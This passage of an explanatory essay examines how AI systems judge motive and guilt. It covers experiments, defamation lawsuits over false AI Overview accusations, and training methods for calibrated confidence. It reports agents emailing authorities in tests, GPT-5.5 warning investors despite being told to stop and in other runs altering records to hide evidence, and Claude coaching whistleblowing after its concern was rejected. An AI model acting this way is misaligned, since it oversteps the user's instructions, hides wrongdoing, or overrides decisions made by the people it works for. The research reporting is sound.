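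These figures don't establish that Gemma is too trusting at first or suitably suspicious once it has a reason, though they might suggest both. Stephan is invented, and the original story contains no direct evidence of motive, so the human answers are guesses and can't be treated as correct answers. People's guesses also vary. The two groups who read about Dr Bauer differed by 0.34 points on duty, perhaps because the researchers recruited them differently or changed the wording slightly.

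The story may not establish Dr Bauer's motive, but the six-point scale had no option for saying so. Strongly disagreeing that Dr Bauer "wanted to harm others" is itself a claim about motive.

A grudge is evidence of a hostile motive but not proof, since people with grudges also report fraud because it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of people who report colleagues mainly want to hurt them, and that these people are six times as likely as the others to have a known grudge. A known grudge then raises the probability of a hostile motive from 10% to 40%, and an agent that attributed malice in every such case would be wrong 60% of the time. Nobody showed the grudge sentence to human participants, so Gemma's 55–93% can't be compared with a human figure. The experiment shows that Gemma responds to the cue but doesn't establish whether its level of suspicion is right.

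The irrelevant sentence about the armchair also changed Gemma's answers. It raised the share that named duty from 35% to 72% when Stephan reported the matter inside the company, and lowered it from 35% to 9% when he went to the regulator. With 100 answers in each group, chance is unlikely to explain either change. Before relying on a model's explanation of a motive, an editor should check whether it stays the same when small, irrelevant details in the case file change.

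### From whistleblowers to suspects

Dr Bauer and Stephan mostly appear as people who expose wrongdoing, so a model that judges them generously might still judge a suspect harshly. The endings in which they keep quiet are a little closer to misconduct, but the results for these conflict. Gemma named self-interest in all of its answers about a silent Stephan, compared with 81% of people's answers. But on the rating scale, it scored a silent Dr Bauer lower than people did on every motive, including self-interest.

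Models may have the opposite bias in criminal cases. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that models lean towards guilt because the legal texts they learn from mostly describe the facts as prosecutors present them. An agent that collects twenty articles accusing company A, and none giving the company's account, would have similarly one-sided evidence.

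### Foreseen harm and intended harm

People's judgments of intent depend partly on whether the result was good or bad. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Most people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment and the chairman cared just as little, most said the chairman did not help it intentionally. Psychologists call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

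*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) looked for the effect in small models, using 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with helpful ones. In one harmful scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentionally the person caused the outcome, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional). The researchers tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

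| Who gave the ratings | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

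The gap grew after fine-tuning in every model, and reached 6.07 in the larger Gemma 2 27B. The human figures are only a rough guide because they come from 22 people, who read 20 of the 80 scenarios. Even so, the three fine-tuned models in the table rated both kinds of side effect as more intentional than people did. So models that attribute little malice to a whistleblower may still readily rate a foreseen harm as deliberate.

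Raimondi and colleagues collected 283 answers per scenario from each model, but repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 assigned the highest level of blame for a harmful side effect in every run.

Raimondi and colleagues almost removed the gap by replacing the fine-tuned model's internal state at a single layer (one of a model's successive processing steps) with that of the version before fine-tuning. With the best choice of layer, the gap fell to 0.03 or less in all three models. But a model that answered 5 to every question would also have no gap, so the smaller gap does not show that the models' judgments improved. The replacement also lowered Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 56% to 46%.

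The effect may not be an error. Knobe has argued that moral judgment is part of how people ordinarily decide what counts as intentional. An investigator can avoid much of this dispute by asking more specific questions. The answer to "Did company A intentionally mislead voters?" can depend on how bad the outcome looks. It would be better to ask whether the company knew that the document was false, and separately whether it wanted voters to believe it.

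### Agents that report suspected wrongdoing

An agent that judges someone guilty may also act on that judgment. In May 2025 the developer Theo Browne released SnitchBench, a test that gives a model evidence of misconduct and tools such as email, then counts how often it contacts the authorities or the media. *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) reports that in a scenario with email and an instruction to act boldly, 77.8% of runs led to contact with the government. In July 2025, Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reported that xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government 100% of the time and the media 80% of the time, and listed o4-mini among the models least likely to do either.

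SnitchBench varied the instructions and the tools but not the strength of the evidence. Even a reporting rate of 100% therefore can't show whether a model found the evidence convincing or would have reported anyone regardless of the evidence. An email tool and an instruction to act boldly also hint at what the model is supposed to do.

Anthropic ran a more systematic test in 2025 with Petri, its tool for automatically testing models in simulated situations. While doing routine tasks such as summarising documents at fictional organisations, the models came across signs of wrongdoing in the files. The models were less likely to try to report it when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the organisation's leaders were not involved, and when the conduct was less serious.

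Some models tried to report conduct that the files explicitly described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests they may have been following a familiar story about corporate wrongdoing. These cases tested whether models could recognise that a known act was innocent. Investigators more often face an act that would clearly be wrong, but lack the evidence to settle who did it or whether they meant to.

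Lynch and colleagues describe a case with more complicated evidence. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder closing a company, and sent investors a notice that they would share $180,000. It then found a $35,000 "consulting fee" to Marcus's personal account and an instruction not to mention a higher total to investors. GPT-5.5 reported both to the lawyer handling the closure. Later, although Marcus had told it to stop, it warned investors: "Please do not rely on the final distribution notice sent earlier today".

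The warning stayed close to what the files supported, since it did not accuse Marcus of fraud or mention a motive. Sending it was still a serious step. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should not act as enforcers of the law, and Lynch and colleagues note that refusing further help is safer if the model is wrong about the user's guilt. In other runs, GPT-5.5 helped Marcus. It altered or created records that could hide evidence against him in 13 of 20 runs. The researchers give no rate for warnings to outsiders.

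In another simulation from July 2026, the evidence was disputed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that Claude warned a fictional version of Anthropic's leadership that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. The simulated chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern, but Claude then coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. The executive could have been part of a cover-up or could have had good reasons for rejecting the concern. A single scenario cannot show whether Claude would have dropped the matter if those reasons had been better.

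Agents also differ in how often they report misconduct to the person they work for. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked alongside another agent that cheated. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in at least 90% of its final reports and Claude Sonnet in 86.7%, while the other models did so in 0–20%. These rates cover only teams in which the other agent had cheated, so they don't show how often a model would accuse an innocent agent.

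None of these tests systematically varied how ambiguous the evidence was while keeping the suspected offence the same. They therefore do not show whether an agent that would report company A based on a payment record would also report it based on a shared hosting provider.

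## False accusations by AI systems in public use

The agents that reported fraud in those tests worked in invented companies, where a false accusation harmed nobody. In ordinary use, AI systems have accused real people and businesses of crimes, and several of the accused have sued. Most of the known cases concern Google's AI Overviews, which do far less research than an agent that writes a long report. But they also use sources to name a culprit, and court papers often include both the accusation and the pages it was based on.

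A complaint contains one side's allegations, and an American judge who lets a case continue has usually assumed that those allegations are true without deciding whether they are.

### Merged identities

The best-documented case comes from Munich. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. The AI Overview began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious practices, connected it with subscription traps, and claimed that the firm changed names to make itself harder to identify. Six days later, the wording had softened to "indications" of scams.

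LG München I (2026) records that the first source listed was a law firm's warning about another business, which did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to that business. The overview therefore mainly got the actor wrong, by attaching a warning to the wrong company. It also made an unsupported claim about intent by saying the company had changed names "to make itself harder to identify". Google cited bad customer reviews of the shop, but the court replied that anonymous reviews did not prove the complaints true, and that these reviews did not describe subscription traps.

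The publishers complained on 2 February, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. Later versions warned readers not to confuse the shop with the other business. The court did not calculate any losses, but found that the accusation could seriously harm the publishers because it concerned their core business.

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, learned of a worse accusation in December 2025. According to the lawsuit described in Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, an AI Overview falsely said that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm, and was on the national sex offender registry. Canadian press reports traced the error to articles about another man with the same surname. If so, the overview again named the wrong person. The Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert after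 seeing the summary and later apologised publicly.

A shared name is weak evidence that two records concern the same person. Before combining records, an agent should find a second matching detail that strangers are unlikely to share, such as a date of birth or a company registration number.

### A role in the story mistaken for guilt

In 2025 a graphic designer in Sydney illustrated a newspaper story about a three-year-old who disappeared in 1970, and the paper credited the designer. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) recounts that Google's AI summaries combined the designer's name with the victim's and presented the designer as the alleged murderer. Google corrected the error quickly, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

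Something similar may have happened to James Keene, who once helped the FBI seek a confession from a suspected serial killer, a story dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes allegations that one version of Google's AI Overviews described Keene as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and another described him as serving a life sentence at Butner, North Carolina. The man Keene informed on has been serving a life sentence at Butner, so the overviews probably attributed that man's sentence to Keene.

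Qian's models made a milder form of this error when they listed hacking groups that a report had mentioned only as background. An agent could avoid this by recording each person's role in each source (author, witness, victim, suspect) and naming someone as a suspect only if a passage gives them that role.

### A conclusion that no source contains

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. The attorney general had taken action against several other solar companies, according to *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting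 AI Overview* (Mealey's, 2025).

The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google linked to contained the accusation. The system may have combined two true statements, that the attorney general had sued solar companies and that Wolf River was one of the state's solar companies, into the false claim that the attorney general had sued Wolf River. An agent could have avoided the error by reading the list of defendants.

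Wolf River has unusually specific evidence of harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes an allegation that one customer ended a $150,000 contract because of the search results, even after the chief executive explained that they were false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and less than three months later estimated its total damages at $110–210 million, but no court has tested these figures.

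### Accusations with no event behind them

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI systems invented both the accusations against him and the sources for them. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), written by the Delaware judge in the case, lists 22 statements from August to October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a criminal conviction, a shooting and involvement in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some concerned an ex-wife who does not exist. Adams notes that Google does not contend the statements are true. If Starbuck is right, the first error was reporting crimes that had not happened, so there were no crimes to attribute to anyone.

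PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes Google's public reply that the claims mostly concerned errors by its early chatbot Bard that it had addressed in 2023. That may be true of the complaint's older examples, but not of the 22 statements on which Starbuck is suing. Starbuck alleges that two people raised the accusations in person and describes fear of a violent attack.

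Part of Starbuck's case rests on a chatbot's answers. The complaint alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, and admitted a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams would not reject the bias theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence, because nobody yet fully knows whether such a system can examine its own programming. That uncertainty is a reason to let the lawsuit continue, but it doesn't make the chatbot's answers credible. A system that can invent a criminal record can also invent a user count or a motive for its makers. Usage logs could confirm the user count, and internal messages or training instructions could confirm the deliberate bias.

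Sorting cases by cause involves some guesswork, since only the companies could trace how a particular answer arose. The Munich overview also fits more than one category, because it merged two businesses and then added a purpose that no source supported.

### When people name the wrong person

People make the same mistakes without AI. On 18 April 2013, three days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the FBI published photographs of two suspects. Reddit and Twitter users thought one of them resembled Sunil Tripathi, a university student who had been missing for a month. That night, users spread a claim that police had named Tripathi over their radio. Journalists who later checked the recordings could not find his name. Tripathi's family received abusive messages before the authorities identified the real bombers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tripathi was later found dead, and had probably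 died before the bombing. Reddit apologised to his family.

A resemblance could never have justified the accusation, because a face shared by only one man in 10,000 would still fit more than ten thousand American men. The supposed police broadcast made the guess look official, much as an invented citation does. The posts were public, so others could trace and challenge them, but an AI Overview may show an accusation to one person at a time. MacIsaac and Wolf River learned of the accusations against them only because other people told them.

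In January 2026, AI-altered images led to similar accusations. After a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people used AI tools to "remove" the mask in stills from videos of the shooting. A model cannot recover features the camera never recorded, so the tools generated plausible faces. Posts attached a name to one of these images, and people accused at least two men with that name, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Neither was involved in the shooting. Although the videos were good evidence of the shooting, the altered images were not evidence of who the agent was.

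### What the courts have decided

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Case | Stage | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | Interim injunction; Google said it would appeal | Google must stop making most of the disputed statements |
| MacIsaac | Withdrawn on 29 July 2026 | Nothing |
| Wolf River | Back in Minnesota state court since January 2026 | Only that Google tried too late to move the case to federal court |
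| Starbuck | Continuing after a ruling of 24 July 2026 | The claim may proceed; nothing on whether it is true |
| Keene | Part of the case continuing; new complaint filed on 14 October 2026 | That part may proceed; nothing on whether it is true |
| Sydney illustrator | No known lawsuit | Nothing |

The Munich judgment is dated 28 May 2026, though Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* gives 12 June and many other accounts place it in June. Google told reporters that the decision was not yet final, though some headlines suggest it was. No appeal ruling appears to have followed.

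The Munich decision has some support from other German courts. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication, and rulings in Frankfurt and Hamm that relied on competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle part of the question.

105.9 The Region (2026), a Canadian radio station, reported in August that MacIsaac had withdrawn his lawsuit, and The Canadian Press (2026) reported that neither side had immediately commented. The withdrawal does not show who was right, since a plaintiff who withdraws may have settled, run out of money, or expected to lose.

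### The defence that users know AI can err

Google argued in the Munich case that sensible users could see the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this did not excuse the false statement. German courts already apply the same principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headline. The judges found that the overview was understandable on its own and did not warn that it might be unreliable. They added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link, a point that is hard to rebut when a company sells the feature as a way to save time.

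OpenAI won with a similar defence in Georgia in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. According to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court considered what a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have believed, and reasoned that this journalist knew ChatGPT might make things up.

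The two courts considered different readers and applied different legal tests, which helps explain the different results. In Georgia, the only reader who mattered was a journalist who knew of the system's faults and did not publish the accusation. In Munich, the court considered an average member of the public reading a search page. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding the company at fault, and Google had to show that most of the damaging factual claims were true. In the United States, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

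This requirement explains why Starbuck's complaint gives so much space to warnings. Starbuck contacted Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, then sent letters to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter. Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that this makes its case considerably stronger.

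Google has also used the defence for AI Overviews in the United States. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) describes a brief in an Illinois federal case, probably Keene's, in which Google argued that disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking overviews as fact. In the facts alleged elsewhere, however, the First Nation cancelled a concert and a customer gave up a $150,000 contract. They evidently believed the summaries, since they acted on them to their own detriment.

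*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that a company should be as liable for an AI system's summaries as for those of human writers, even if this makes some products unprofitable. The main risk is that companies will respond by suppressing true warnings along with false ones. In the Munich case, the law firm's article could have helped people who had received a doubtful invoice from the other business. Readers would lose that help if a search engine hid the article to avoid a lawsuit, so the better remedy is to identify the right company.

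### Why "reportedly" does not make an accusation safe

If an agent writes "company A reportedly ran the forty websites", the word "reportedly" generally does not shift legal responsibility to the original source. Under the repetition rule in England and many other common-law countries, someone who repeats a defamatory allegation is generally as liable as the person who first made it, so proving that a newspaper printed the accusation is not a sufficient defense. American law has a similar rule. In 1990 the US Supreme Court also held, in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, that adding "in my opinion" does not protect a statement that implies a false fact.

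There are exceptions, mainly for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings. In the Australian murder case, a politician had named the suspect in parliament, and newspapers can usually report such statements. An AI summary that replaces the suspect's name with an illustrator's isn't accurate, so it would be unlikely to qualify.

More specific hedges can change what a publisher has to prove. English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. To defend a statement that there are reasonable grounds to suspect company A, a publisher would need facts about the company's own conduct, such as payments for the servers. Suspicion from several newspapers would not be enough.

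The Munich judgment applies a different distinction with a similar result. German law separates statements of fact, which evidence can prove or disprove, from opinions, which have wider protection. Facts include "inner facts" about a person's mind, so an unqualified statement about why company A acted may need proof just as a statement about its payments would. A conclusion that readers can recognise as the writer's conjecture usually counts as opinion, but an opinion loses much of its protection if the facts given for it are false. The court treated the statement about dubious practices as an opinion and banned it because it relied on a nonexistent connection with the other business. It also banned the softer claim that there were "indications" of scams.

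Intelligence standards also call for separating evidence from judgment, so an agent that follows them already does part of what German law favors, though it still has to get the evidence right. The court gave Google's free-speech interest less weight because the opinion was produced by an algorithm and was not a person's conviction, so an AI company may have less room for error than a newspaper columnist.

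The word "reportedly" can also be false. According to Keene's complaint, one overview attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia, but the article contained no such claim. If so, the overview was wrong about both Keene and its source. If an editor decides to repeat an accusation at all, it is better to write who made it, when, on what evidence, and whether anyone has confirmed it, so that readers can check each detail. The editor may still need a lawyer, since precise wording does not remove liability for a false accusation.

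### How often this happens

Court cases cannot show how often AI systems accuse people falsely. In its article on Wolf River, PPC Land counted at least six American defamation lawsuits over AI in two years, but nobody knows how many false accusations led to no lawsuit. To sue, a victim has to learn of the accusation, save a copy before the answer changes, and be able to pay a lawyer. Businesses and public figures are more likely than private individuals to manage this. Google may appear often in these cases because many people use its search engine, not because it has a higher rate of error.

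Schneier and Sanders cite tests that found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews, and calculate that this amounts to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. They assume that every Google search produces an overview, so their figure is too high. Most of these mistakes also don't accuse anyone, so the error rate for ordinary facts is a poor guide to the number of people in MacIsaac's position.

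## Training experiments on calibrated claims

An AI system that accuses the wrong company may be doing what its training rewarded. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If only correct answers earn points, this training encourages guessing, as accuracy tests do, because a wrong name scores no lower than "I don't know".

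*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search fails. Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their preferences learn to sound confident.

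### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above *t*.

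At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Suppose the agent assigns a 57% probability to the claim that company A ran the forty websites, the figure from before it allowed for planted traces. The expected score for making the claim is 0.57 × 1 − 0.43 × 3 = −0.72 points, so the agent should abstain.

The result also depends on whether the grader scores each claim separately or the whole sentence at once. The claim that the sites published a forged document has a probability of 98% and an expected score of 0.92 points. The whole accusation, including the motive, has a probability of 34% and an expected score of −1.64. If the agent receives one score for the whole sentence, it does best to write nothing, and readers lose a well-supported finding about the event. Scoring each claim separately should lead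 the agent to report the event and leave out the name.

A developer could set a higher confidence threshold for names than for events. At a 95% threshold, a model would lose 19 points for a wrong name. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake causes, but consider this impractical because the harm varies between uses. They prefer to state a threshold in each question, even an arbitrary one, so that one model can learn to answer more or less cautiously as required. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not train a model this way.

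A drawback of the rule for investigators is that an agent with 57% confidence and one with 5% confidence both answer "I don't know". An editor deciding whether to spend another week on company A would want to know how confident the agent was.

### Paying for an honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a probability with every answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score:

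reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

Here *z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated probability. Suppose again that the claim about company A is true 57% of the time. An agent that states 95% gets a penalty of 0.0025 when it is right and 0.9025 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.57 × 0.0025 + 0.43 × 0.9025 = 0.39. An agent that states 57% gets a penalty of 0.1849 when it is right and 0.3249 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.25. No other stated probability has a lower average penalty.

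The point for correctness keeps a model from benefiting by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%. If the Brier score were the whole reward, this strategy would work, because the deliberate falsehood would have no penalty while an honest answer at 57% would have an expected penalty of 0.25. With the point included, an honest answer with probability *p* gains *p* for correctness and loses *p*(1 − *p*) to the Brier penalty, on average, which leaves *p*². The answer at 57% therefore scores 0.32 on average and the deliberate falsehood scores 0, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most probable.

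Damani and colleagues prove that other penalties also work if they are capped and the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic penalty, another common proper scoring rule, has no cap. Under it, the honest claim at 57% would score about 0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11 on average, so the model would do better to name somebody it knew was innocent and state 0% confidence, which would score 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

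| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six new tasks | Calibration error, six new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the task it trained on, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost less than a point of accuracy. On new tasks, its calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half that of the model trained only for correctness but still large. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks.

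The calibration error of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that stated 62% for every answer would also have almost none. That model's Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. AUROC shows the difference better. It is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. RLCR scored 0.69. It had learned how often it was right but was much worse at telling which answers were right, which is what an editor judging a single accusation needs to know.

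The probabilities for competing answers also added up to more than 100% on some new tasks, as they did for Friedman's NATO officials. RLCR encourages the agent to name someone in every case, because *p*² is positive for any suspect who might be guilty, so someone else has to decide which names are probable enough to publish.

### Scores for sentences and claims

A report makes many claims, and an editor learns very little from one probability for all of them. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During training, a checking model graded each sentence's accuracy against web pages about the subject. The reward was highest when the confidence score matched the grade. It used a logarithmic penalty, which is heavy for extreme errors. Raising the confidence in a false sentence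 from 90% to 99% doubles this penalty from 2.3 to 4.6, while the Brier score only rises from 0.81 to 0.98.

The researchers trained the models on short texts about subjects that people had asked chatbots about, then tested them on other such subjects and on two new collections. On biographies, one of the new collections, Llama's Brier score was 0.10, compared with 0.20 using LUQ, an established method that generates several answers and measures how well they agree. The new method was also about 20 times faster because the model writes only one answer. Results also improved on short trivia questions, and the length and accuracy of the texts stayed about the same.

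The reward doesn't penalise a false sentence if the model gives it a low score. "Company A ran the websites (1 out of 10)" could therefore earn nearly full marks, though publishing it would still accuse the company. A developer would have to remove such sentences before anyone outside the investigation read them. A sentence can also contain an event, an actor and a motive, and an editor couldn't tell from a single score of 5 which of them was doubtful.

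*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) deals with this second problem by splitting an answer into separate claims, each with its own probability. Liu and Wang first tried a single reward for both true claims and accurate probabilities, similar to RLCR, and about 95% of the probabilities ended up above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims were true, so it could easily score well by stating high confidence everywhere. The training also compared whole answers, and differences in what they claimed affected those comparisons much more than differences in calibration.

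Their method, CURE, trains the two skills separately. The model first learns the format and how to make relevant, checkable claims. It then sees pairs of answers that make the same claims with different probabilities and learns to prefer the one whose probabilities better match the evidence. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards true claims but excludes the words and numbers that express confidence from the reward, so that this stage doesn't undo the calibration.

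In this last stage, a true claim gains 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a lower threshold. The claim about company A, which has a 57% chance of being true, would lose 0.03 points on average.

Liu and Wang tested CURE with Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions that need long answers. The share of true claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 65.9% on another, which asked for biographies. AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67 on the third. A smaller Qwen model also improved. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from how the researchers measured it, because CURE lists its own claims, while a separate program extracted them from the other models' answers.

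Calibration error on the biographies rose from 0.12 to 0.19. Liu and Wang explain that the original model was often wrong and gave uniformly low probabilities, which happened to match its low accuracy. But that would not explain why the original model also ranked its biographical claims slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.68 after training. The biography results should worry developers of AI investigators because claims about what particular people did are closer to accusations than most of the other material.

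### An agent that estimates confidence as it searches

Unlike these models, the research agent described in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) searches for evidence while it writes. One part divides the topic into sections and small questions, another thinks, searches and reads, and a third writes the report. The searching model updates a confidence score after each step. It learned to produce these scores through earlier reinforcement learning that rewarded both accuracy and appropriate confidence.

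On a set of difficult search questions, the agent's calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. The improvement over these models from 2024 and 2025 is small, and the error is still too large for an editor to rely on the agent's confidence scores. On another test, the agent's reports scored 34 out of 100 for quality, while the best commercial research agent scored 49. Yuan and colleagues did not measure whether the confidence scores in finished reports were accurate.

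They describe the score as a judgment of how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion, not as the probability that the final answer is correct. That is closer to analytic confidence than to likelihood, but the test treats the score as a likelihood. A developer using such an agent would need to decide which of the two its scores represent.

Another problem is that an agent's confidence can rise when it sees the same evidence twice. In one of their examples, an agent was researching the principles of Duan Yongping, a Chinese investor, and its search results included a sentence listing three of them. Its confidence was 3. It then opened the page, which gave it the same sentence, and its confidence rose to 8. If opening a newspaper article had the same effect, an agent could become much surer that company A was guilty without learning anything new.

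### Matching words to the model's own uncertainty

A model might name company A in half of its attempts at a question and another firm in the rest, yet write "company A certainly ran the websites" whenever it names A. That wording would misrepresent the model's uncertainty even if company A did run them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid this. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence from how consistently the model gave the same answer, and rewarded the model when its stated confidence was close to that estimate. The reward also covered correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

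"Metacognitive" means that the model also judges its own performance. After writing an answer, it predicts what share of its confidence scores will match its internal confidence. If it predicts 0.6 and the true share is 0.8, its self-assessment score is 1 − (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.96. The training already favours answers whose stated confidence is more faithful than average, and it multiplies this preference by one plus the self-assessment score, here 1.96. A prediction of 0.1 would reduce the multiplier to 1.51.

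Liu and colleagues trained four small Qwen and Llama models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten sets of questions, including some on mathematics and science. The main measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that stated and internal confidence always match.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Special prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
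| Reinforcement learning with self-assessment | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The gains carried over well to new tasks. Training on three other collections instead gave scores of 0.80 or 0.81. The much larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 and 0.70 with a special prompt. Another model then replaced the numbers with suitable phrases, such as hedges, and the scores hardly changed.

This training would prevent the agent from hiding its doubts, but not from being consistently wrong. If a planted comment in the websites' code leads the agent to company A in ten out of ten attempts, "company A almost certainly ran the websites" would faithfully express the agent's confidence. For Llama, internal confidence matched the truth less closely with self-assessment added than with ordinary reinforcement learning (a Brier score of 0.26 versus 0.20).

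### Learning when to stop

Teaching a model when to abstain is harder than the penalty rule suggests. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and an amount *c* between them for a safe alternative, such as "I don't know". An attempt has a higher expected score than the safe alternative only if its chance of success is above *c*, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale. But under standard training methods, some models learned to abstain every time. Once a model abstains nearly every time, nearly all its responses earn the same score, and it has almost nothing to learn from.

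Their solution, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error)

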